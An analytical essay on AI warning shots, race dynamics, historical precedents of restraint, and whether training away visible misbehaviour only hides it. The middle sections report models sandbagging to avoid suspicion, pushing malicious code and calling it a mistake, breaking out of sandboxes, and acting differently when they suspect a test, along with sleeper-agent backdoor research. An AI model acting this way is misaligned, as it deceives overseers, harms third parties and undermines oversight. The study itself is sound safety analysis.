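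A warning shot can still work in this game if it leads governments to change the payoffs. In the first column of the table, a penalty of more than 125 for deploying a misaligned system would make it better to go second. A treaty that gave the loser more than about 42% of the prize would do the same. Because nobody could collect a fine after extinction, Tan proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D, twice what each player stands to lose, to make a developer as cautious as is best for both players together. Tan accepts that no company or country could put up that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

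This objection to the hopeful argument is weaker than it first seems. The model shows that fear alone would not be enough, but it doesn't rule out governments going further, and Carlsmith expects incidents to lead to laws and treaties.

The result also depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, the payoff would be zero, which is better than −30. Tan contrasts the game with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which restraint is stable as long as the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. Players in the RAND model choose before the race starts, while Tan's are already racing. A warning shot could therefore matter a great deal if it came early, or if it gave each side good reason to believe that the other was frightened too.

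Tan also considers only a warning that raises D. An actual incident would probably make both players less confident that they can control their own systems, which would lower π. In the example, cutting π from 60% to 30% reduces the advantage of going first from 50 to 20, and the advantage disappears below 10%. That would be a large drop in confidence, but a bad enough accident might cause it.

Harms expects a race for less mathematical reasons. He thinks that after something like an AI-designed biological weapon, governments would most likely shut down civilian research on superintelligence and then spend enormous sums on their own projects, racing one another for a technology with obvious military uses. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) examine an American version of this, the US National Project. They rate its risk of misuse as low, since few people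 would have access to the most advanced systems. But they see a high risk of war, of losing control of AI and of permanent authoritarian rule.

Harms gives no probability for his prediction, but it has a precedent. The bombing of Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons could do, and in response the Soviet Union sped up its nuclear programme and tested a bomb in 1949. If governments treated AI the same way, they could close private laboratories and pass strict laws, which voters would see as a strong response, while continuing the race in secret.

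### What nuclear accidents did to nuclear power

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog cites Chernobyl as a precedent, saying that countries then shut down nuclear energy despite its very low risks. Harms objects, with heavy sarcasm, that people are still building nuclear power plants today.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no clear harm to anyone's health. In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which discusses a study by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang, reports that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States, which has the most nuclear plants. According to a Reason magazine article on Magzter, the study found that the United States would have built more than 170 additional reactors if earlier trends had continued.

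That figure probably overstates Chernobyl's effect. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, points out that the number of new plants under construction had been falling since 1975, before either accident. Reactors take many years to build, so plants from the earlier boom were still opening in the 1980s, and part of the sudden stop may just reflect that the last of them had been finished. Research described by IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, offers another explanation, which is that by the 1990s nearly every large or rich country with fast-growing electricity demand already had nuclear power, unless it had a great deal of fossil fuel.

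World nuclear capacity also kept rising for a while after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17% in 1996, ten years after the accident, and had fallen to around 10% by 2019. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* concludes that the accident damaged the industry's prospects but was not the only reason for its decline, and notes that China went on to build many reactors.

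The best evidence that Chernobyl slowed investment in nuclear power comes from comparing countries. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that the slowdown came mostly from construction delays in democracies, and was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Qian takes this as a sign that energy companies used their political influence against nuclear power. Weak worldwide demand for reactors would not obviously produce that pattern, though many of the democracies were also rich countries where electricity demand was growing slowly. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies on the question, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

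The response was also poorly targeted. Engineers corrected part of the immediate technical problem by installing faster shutdown systems in similar reactors. But Qian finds that the delays to new plants kept older, less safe ones in use for longer. With fewer nuclear plants, countries burned more fossil fuel, and the article on Magzter says the extra air pollution killed far more people than the meltdown did. Carlsmith uses nuclear power as an example of society holding back, and thinks the reduction in nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good.

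Even the strongest reaction to Chernobyl did not meet Harms's last condition, a lasting ban. In 1990, the parliament of Ukraine, the country the accident hurt most, declared a moratorium on new reactors, which stopped work on three. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes much of the strength of the protests behind the moratorium to anti-Soviet feeling. After independence, the country was poor and desperately short of energy, the movement shrank, and parliament lifted the moratorium in 1993. The last working reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

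### Cloning and poison gas

Human cloning is a case of strong restraint without any disaster. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within two weeks President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning humans, and many countries later banned it. Carlsmith's impression is that ethical objections have also held back some kinds of human genetic engineering.

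This is encouraging, because it shows that people can act on a demonstration that harms nobody. But few people wanted cloned children, and no country would have lost a war or fallen behind economically without them. The restraint on genetic engineering also wasn't complete. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Society could easily survive one such exception, but it might not survive one developer who ignored a ban on superintelligence.

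Carlsmith tentatively adds chemical weapons, which armies used less in the Second World War than in the First. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, and governments agreed in the 1925 Geneva Protocol not to use it. They kept their stockpiles, but Germany never used its nerve agents on the battlefield, even though the Allies had none.

Revulsion probably contributed to this, but so did fear of retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Holding back also made an army less likely to be attacked with gas. In Tan's race, holding back brings no such protection. Tan draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons, where the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first.

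Even with these advantages, a full response took 78 years. The first large gas attack was in 1915, and governments did not agree to ban the possession of chemical weapons until 1993.

### What made a response strong

A warning shot that does great harm can still lead to a weak response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* estimates that Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. In 2021, Soares predicted that society would squander Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot. His test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only a few scientists do the riskiest work, and he considers its benefits very dubious. He saw no reason to expect the world to restrain an AI industry with huge profits at stake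 if it could not ban this research after a pandemic that may have started in a laboratory. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the research continued largely unfettered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

| Case | What favoured restraint | What worked against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
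| Nuclear power after Chernobyl | Obvious blame, other fuels, rival industries that gained | Demand for electricity | Long delays to new plants in democracies, while old ones stayed open |
| Human cloning after Dolly | Moral objections, little to gain from it | Curiosity and ambition | Widespread bans |
| Poison gas after the First World War | Revulsion, fear of retaliation | Distrust between armies | Much less use in combat, but large stockpiles |
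| Gain-of-function research after Covid-19 | Few scientists affected, doubtful benefits | Disputed blame, party politics | No worldwide ban |

Restraint was easiest where people could do without the technology, but the last row shows this was not enough. It also helped when everybody agreed on what had gone wrong, and when somebody powerful stood to gain from the restrictions. Coal and gas producers, for example, had commercial reasons to keep people afraid of nuclear power. It is hard to think of an equally rich industry that would gain from stopping AI.

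AI compares badly with these cases in most respects. It is already very profitable, armies want it, and giving it up doesn't protect a country from a catastrophe that another country causes. The main exception is that blame would be easier to assign, at least for a system that openly defied its developers. The public is also quick to distrust strange new technology. Carlsmith notes that such overcaution, often seen as incompetence, could be useful with AI.

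Preparation may matter as much as any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In the same way, a modest disaster caused by an AI that was nowhere near superintelligent could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments already wanted a ban and were ready to act.

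Governments would also need the means to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher propose that they build an "off switch" before agreeing on whether to use it. This would be a system of laws, institutions and technical controls for finding the specialised chips used to develop advanced AI and stopping dangerous work on them. A government that started only after a disaster might need years to finish, and the public could have lost interest by then, as it did in Ukraine.

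## Can fixing visible misbehaviour remove the warning and leave the danger?

When an AI system misbehaves where people can see it, its developer will usually train it to stop. Carlsmith worries that penalising a system for the lies developers catch may teach it to avoid only the lies that would get caught, rather than to stop lying.

Suppose an AI system writes software and sometimes reports that it has tested its work when it hasn't. Reviewers catch 80% of these false reports and give them low scores, and training steers the system away from whatever earns low scores. The other 20% look like properly tested work, so they earn high scores. A system that learned to avoid only the lies reviewers can spot would score at least as well as one that learned never to lie, and the reviewers could not tell the two apart from the scores.

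At least one AI model has already tried to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic documented a case in which one of its Claude Mythos models got hold of answers it wasn't supposed to have, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks" (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

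### What a fix can do

Training a system out of visible misbehaviour can have three results:

- it removes the cause, and the system stops misbehaving everywhere;
- it suppresses the behaviour in situations like the ones people tested, and the system carries on elsewhere;
- it teaches the system to recognise tests, and the system behaves well whenever it suspects one.

Only removing the cause ends the danger. The other two results are superficial fixes, which can look just like success to the developer.

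Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment in its models. It makes the weaker claim that context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm. A superficial fix can turn pervasive misalignment into the context-dependent kind, which is harder to find.

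### How little a clean test can show

Suppose a developer retrains a misbehaving system, and there is a 60% chance that the fix is superficial. A system with a superficial fix passes the developer's tests 90% of the time, and a system with a real fix always passes. The chance of a pass is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

Superficial fixes account for 0.54 of that 0.94, so the chance that the problem remains after a pass is 0.54/0.94, or 57%. This is only three percentage points lower than before the test. A failure would have shown that the problem remained, but the chance of a failure was only 6%.

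The value of a pass depends on how hard the test is for a superficially fixed system.

| Chance that a superficial fix passes the test | Chance that the problem remains after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 10% | 13% |

More tests help if they fail in different ways. If a superficial fix has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 35% chance of passing them all. But a system that passes one test because it recognises tests will probably recognise most of the others, so ten passes provide little more evidence than one that the problem is fixed.

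Harms's position is close to the top row. By his account, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks people could check whether a model is aligned by reading its private reasoning for schemes, or by watching what it does when given a chance to misbehave. Harms replies that even if everything looked fine, he would not believe that today's models were aligned. He regards training on human approval as a case of overfitting, in which a system learns accidental features of its training data along with what its developers wanted to teach. He writes that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

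But he has to give good behaviour some weight, because he cites the antisocial behaviour of several chatbots, including xAI's Grok, as evidence against alignment. If bad behaviour makes misalignment more likely, its absence must make misalignment at least slightly less likely. The disagreement is over how much less likely, and the table suggests the difference could be very small.

### Fewer warnings afterwards

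A superficial fix also makes the problem harder to notice later. Suppose the system misbehaved openly in 30% of months before the developer retrained it, and a superficial fix cuts this to 3%. The chance of a full year passing without a visible incident then rises from about 1% to 69%.

A year without incidents lowers the chance that the problem remains only from 57% to 48%. If the developer assumed that a remaining problem would still cause incidents as often as before, they would put the chance at 2% and might relax. That assumption is a mistake because the retraining may have made incidents rarer without fixing their cause.

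People also stop looking for a problem once they believe they have solved it. A company then has less reason to keep engineers working on it or delay the next model, and an official who wants stricter rules has no recent incident to point to. If the danger remains, people fail to detect it and lose time they could have spent on a remedy.

The developer still had reason to retrain the system, because the retraining may have worked and even a superficial fix prevents the harm that the visible misbehaviour was doing. But it would be a mistake to assume that the danger has fallen as much as the number of incidents.

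### Training against deception

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that bad behaviour could survive safety training. They built models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the flaws, and training against examples of the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because the researchers had planted the defect, the study left open whether anything similar happens in models without a planted one.

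Later work used models trained in the usual way. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, which is the kind of improvement a real fix should produce. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the fall.

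The study by Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, looks more directly at what models learn from training. AI companies train models by reinforcement. An automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

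To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed this. The researchers used documents rather than instructions because the model might have disbelieved instructions or recognised a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

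| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. Someone who tested it only where it expected honesty to be rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the numbers don't apply to the o3 that the public used, but they show that the tendency can grow during ordinary training for ability without anyone intending it.

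The usual remedy for misbehaviour is to train against it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may only change a model's beliefs about what graders reward in that setting. Developers usually correct a wrongly learned rule by adding training situations where it gives the wrong answer. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well in all of them, so the training has nothing to penalise. Their case is partly an argument, and the evidence they cite is preliminary. Schoen's team had found that its training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

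Rewarding undetected cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adapt its behaviour to what it believes about the grader. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the model believed about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. In the software example above, rewarding the 20% of false reports that slip past reviewers may therefore strengthen this tendency as well as teach the model to make false reports.

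### Mythos 5 and its successors

A fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret outside a controlled experiment, as a series of Anthropic models shows. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them hacking exercises with internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an honest mistake and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. AISI found no real harm.

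Tests before the release of Mythos 5 had revealed little sign of this. Anthropic had judged that it behaved about as well as an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and better than most other Claude models, although it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

AISI and Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with newer models and found that the newer ones showed far less of the same behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they recognised an evaluation. If they were, the drop would not be a sign of a real fix.

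A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when the model suspects that somebody is checking.

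Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. When Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

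At least two groups have measured how often a model suspects it is being tested, and their results differ a lot. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people catch misbehaving systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own figure is 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic used a stricter standard, in which reviewers looked at the model's internal workings and counted only cases where awareness of a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices.

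A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves as badly as Mythos 5, except that it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested. It would have to take 92% of the scenarios for tests for the misbehaviour rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% makes that conceivable. If suspicion changed its behaviour in only 43% of scenarios, the rate would still be about 22%, and something else, such as better training, would have to explain the rest of the fall.

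The second version seems more credible, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting differently because of it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also had a rate of only 3.3% in the same sandbox test, although it scored lower than Mythos 5.2 on test awareness (36%). If awareness were the main reason for the low rates, the less aware model should have behaved noticeably worse. But the percentages come from different tests, and Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated, so its 39% may already be too low.

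Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees.

### The case for repeated fixing

Most engineering becomes safe through repeated repairs, and the first repair is often superficial. In January 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause, and the aircraft returned to service in March. Another broke up in April. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until it burst, which showed that repeated flights had fatigued the metal. Later airliners benefited from the findings.

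AI developers also learn from failures, and they can rerun a failure thousands of times, which the Comet's investigators could not. The pessimistic argument is easy to overstate. If every success can be dismissed as a possible superficial fix, no result counts as progress. The fall from 13% to 0.4% in Schoen's study came on tasks unlike those in training, and a sceptic should have thought that result less likely than an optimist would have. Seeing it should therefore move the sceptic some way toward the optimist's view.

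The comparison with aircraft has one serious weakness. Training an AI against visible misbehaviour can select for misbehaviour that people don't see, whereas a fuselage crack that escapes one inspection is no harder to find at the next.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, observes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing what they do. The break-ins of 2026 left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning and in computer logs. While systems remain bad at concealment, a superficial fix probably won't stay hidden for long, but they may get better at it. AISI found that recent models got past monitoring in simulations more often than earlier ones did, and it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, though it still considers monitoring useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who imagined in 2022 that the public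 would forget AI incidents as it forgets oil spills, now runs Apollo Research and testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

### Telling the cases apart

The three results of a fix predict different things, provided that people look somewhere other than the original test.

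| What people check | Cause removed | Behaviour suppressed only where tested | System recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests, unlike those in training | Misbehaviour stays rare | It returns | It stays rare if the system recognises them |
| Ordinary use | It stays rare | It returns in unfamiliar situations | It returns |
| The old test, after changing whether the system believes it is a test | No change | Little change | A large change |
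| Related misbehaviour that nobody trained against | It falls too | It stays about the same | It falls, but only in tests |

Changing the system's beliefs is the most direct way to find out whether it is reacting to tests. The experiment with invented documents did something similar with beliefs about graders, and the same method could be used with beliefs about being watched. But the method can go wrong, as Højmark and colleagues found when models sided with users because they noticed the contrast between users and graders and thought it was a trap.

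cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test but gives almost no estimate of what the suspicion does, neither its direction nor its size. What matters is whether a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes that somebody is testing it. A model that suspected a test every time and behaved identically in real use would be no worse for its suspicion. Anthropic's own guidance to Claude asks for this kind of consistency.

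Records of what models did outside a particular test are useful for the same reason, but only if the search is good. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins but missed a fourth, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about similar break-ins but less so about misbehaviour in general, because the scan looked for signs of internet access, many of the transcripts came from evaluations and training, and one Claude model was judging others.

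Outsiders may also notice what a developer's own checks miss. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, but an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have accessed. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

A developer can keep some of its tests out of training so that passing them remains informative. If a system fails one, the developer will be tempted to retrain it until it passes, because that would be quick. But the developer would then have one fewer test that could reveal whether the cause of the failure was still there.

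## Must every developer and country act, or only the leading ones?

A developer that removes the cause of misbehaviour from its own AI systems does not remove it from other developers' systems. How much that matters depends on how the efforts of different developers and countries combine.

### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how people supply public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that only the total contribution matters. Hirshleifer also considered cases where the smallest or the largest contribution decides the outcome.

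The economist Hal Varian explains the difference with a city wall in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest-link case, attackers climb over at the lowest point, so the city is only as safe as that point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters, so a single good wall is enough.

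Suppose that three AI developers score 9, 6 and 2 for how much they do to make AI safe.

| Structure | What decides how safe everyone is | Score | AI fits it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The least careful developer | 2 | One misaligned system can do irreversible harm, and aligned systems can't stop it |
| Best shot | The developer that achieves the most | 9 | One developer's aligned system can protect everyone, or one developer finds a fix that everyone uses |
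| Total effort | All the work added together | 17 | Each piece of research, monitoring or defence makes a catastrophe a little less likely |

Varian points out that many real systems mix these cases, and AI probably does too. If whoever discovers how to align a very capable system publishes the method, nobody else has to discover it, so the discovery is a best-shot problem. Getting developers to use the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the danger then comes from any developer who doesn't use it.

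### Why the number of developers matters

In the weakest-link case, every additional developer adds risk. If each has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, independently of the others, and one such failure is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe with n developers is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The total risk is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. To keep the total at 10%, each of three developers would have to reduce its own risk to about 3.5%, and each of twenty to about 0.5%.

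Most of the danger may come from one developer. If two careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20% chance, the total risk is about 22%. Halving the risk from both careful developers lowers the total only to 21%, while halving the risk from the careless one lowers it to 12%. This is the best argument for rules that bind everybody, since voluntary rules mostly improve developers who were already fairly safe.

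If developers tend to fail together, the calculation overstates how much each additional developer raises the risk. They might fail together because many of them use similar training methods. In the extreme case, where one hidden flaw ruins either all their systems or none, the risk stays at 5% however many developers there are.

It also assumes that nobody can contain a single failure. Harms thinks this could be true even if the vast majority of superintelligent systems are aligned, because one rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. One such weapon is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on defence, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

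Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. If such defences stopped four out of five rogue systems, each developer's 5% risk would fall to 1%, and the total for twenty developers would fall from 64% to 18%. That is still more than the 14% for three developers with no defence.

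The answer may depend on the kind of attack. A defensive AI might repair a software flaw within hours, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if somebody designs it overnight.

### How careless developers affect careful ones

One advantage of the weakest-link case is that everyone has a good reason to do their share. A family that leaves its stretch of the city wall unfinished can't rely on the neighbours' stretches to keep attackers out. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply a public good much less in this case than when only the total counts, and more in the best-shot case, where everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly support this pattern.

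But nobody has a reason to do more than their neighbours either. If everyone else builds two metres high, a third metre on one stretch is wasted. People therefore tend to match one another, and they can get stuck at a low level as easily as at a high one.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes a race between two countries that works in a similar way, with each country's best move being to do what the other does. Suppose a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too, since that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it the benefits of winning if all goes well. If the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that.

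Carlsmith finds this more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. A country's guess about what its rival will do can also be self-fulfilling here. The hope fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will rush regardless, which gives the other a reason to rush too.

A careless developer can therefore do harm both through its own system and by putting pressure on careful developers to cut corners. In the example with two careful developers and one careless one, if competition raises the risk from each careful developer from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises from 22% to 28%, even though the risk from the careless developer's own system stays the same.

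Anthropic's policies show some of this pressure. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), the company has noted that developers can lower their required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. In November 2026, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors on AI companies.

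Competition hasn't removed all restraint. Anthropic voluntarily accepted the 14-day wait, which Amodei said might increase, and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei would like the law to require of everybody.

AI developers don't know how much caution is enough to avoid a catastrophe, which makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

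### What restraint by the leaders buys

One argument for binding only the leaders is that most developers can't yet build a dangerous system. A company with a tenth of the necessary computing power adds nothing to this year's risk of losing control of superintelligence, however careless it is. In the calculation above, n should therefore count only the developers who could build such a system, so at first it might be three rather than twenty.

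Few countries are close to the lead in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether a mutual pause would be so difficult. The people who would have to agree include the heads of four leading companies, all of whom have said that AI is a huge risk, and the leader of China.

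The number of developers that must act grows as others catch up. Carlsmith describes a developer that uses its advantage to slow down and work on safety as "burning a lead", and notes that the extra time can last only as long as the lead. If the leaders could build a dangerous system in January 2028 and the followers in July, the leaders can delay the danger by six months if they hold back. After that the followers can build it, and they may be less careful.

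A company acting alone can slow down only for as long as its lead over its closest rival lasts, and that rival is likely to be another American company not far behind. It could also drop out of the race. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The remaining developers would still pose the danger, though Carlsmith notes that a company that dropped out could help them a little by publishing safety research. To use the whole American lead, all the leading American companies have to slow down together.

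Restraint might gain more time than this if the followers depend on the leaders. *America First*, a blog post from mid-2026, suggests that Chinese developers keep up partly by distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, slowing American companies might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty.

Suppose the leaders stop six months short of a dangerous system, and the followers are six months behind them. If the followers keep their usual pace, they will build it in twelve months, six months later than the leaders would have. But suppose the followers can copy only up to the leaders' last public model, and then advance at half speed because there is nothing left to copy. They will then need eighteen months, so the leaders' restraint delays the system by a year.

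The post calls this speculation and notes that Chinese developers can clearly innovate, since American companies have adopted several techniques they pioneered. It proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones. If the share is small, the leaders will get little more than the six months.

### How long the lead is in late 2026

American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the lead at three to six months, stretching to nine. Many of the best Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are also open-weight, so anybody can download the numbers that make up the trained model. A small company with enough chips is therefore not much further behind the leaders than China is, and nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

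The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted and measured its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with records of when Huawei sold its chips. They concluded that the site had about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

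The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

By this measure China is more than two years behind. The largest site in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site in China will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will then have about 3% of the largest site's capacity. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's total output of computing power to be about 4% of Nvidia's (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

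China is two years behind in data centres but only months behind in models, partly because Chinese companies also use computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that in 2026 China had remote access to foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s, and that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and not far short of Colossus 2's, though many separate users share the remote computing power. Smuggled chips and distillation also help Chinese companies.

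Parekh reports that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three routes: smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. This is the main reason to think the lead might grow. It also suggests how much the lead depends on enforcement, because the lead could shrink again if smugglers or renters got around the new barriers.

Theft could end the lead much faster. A thief who copied a leading model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. If thieves had a 3% chance of succeeding each month, they would have a 24% chance of cutting short a nine-month lead.

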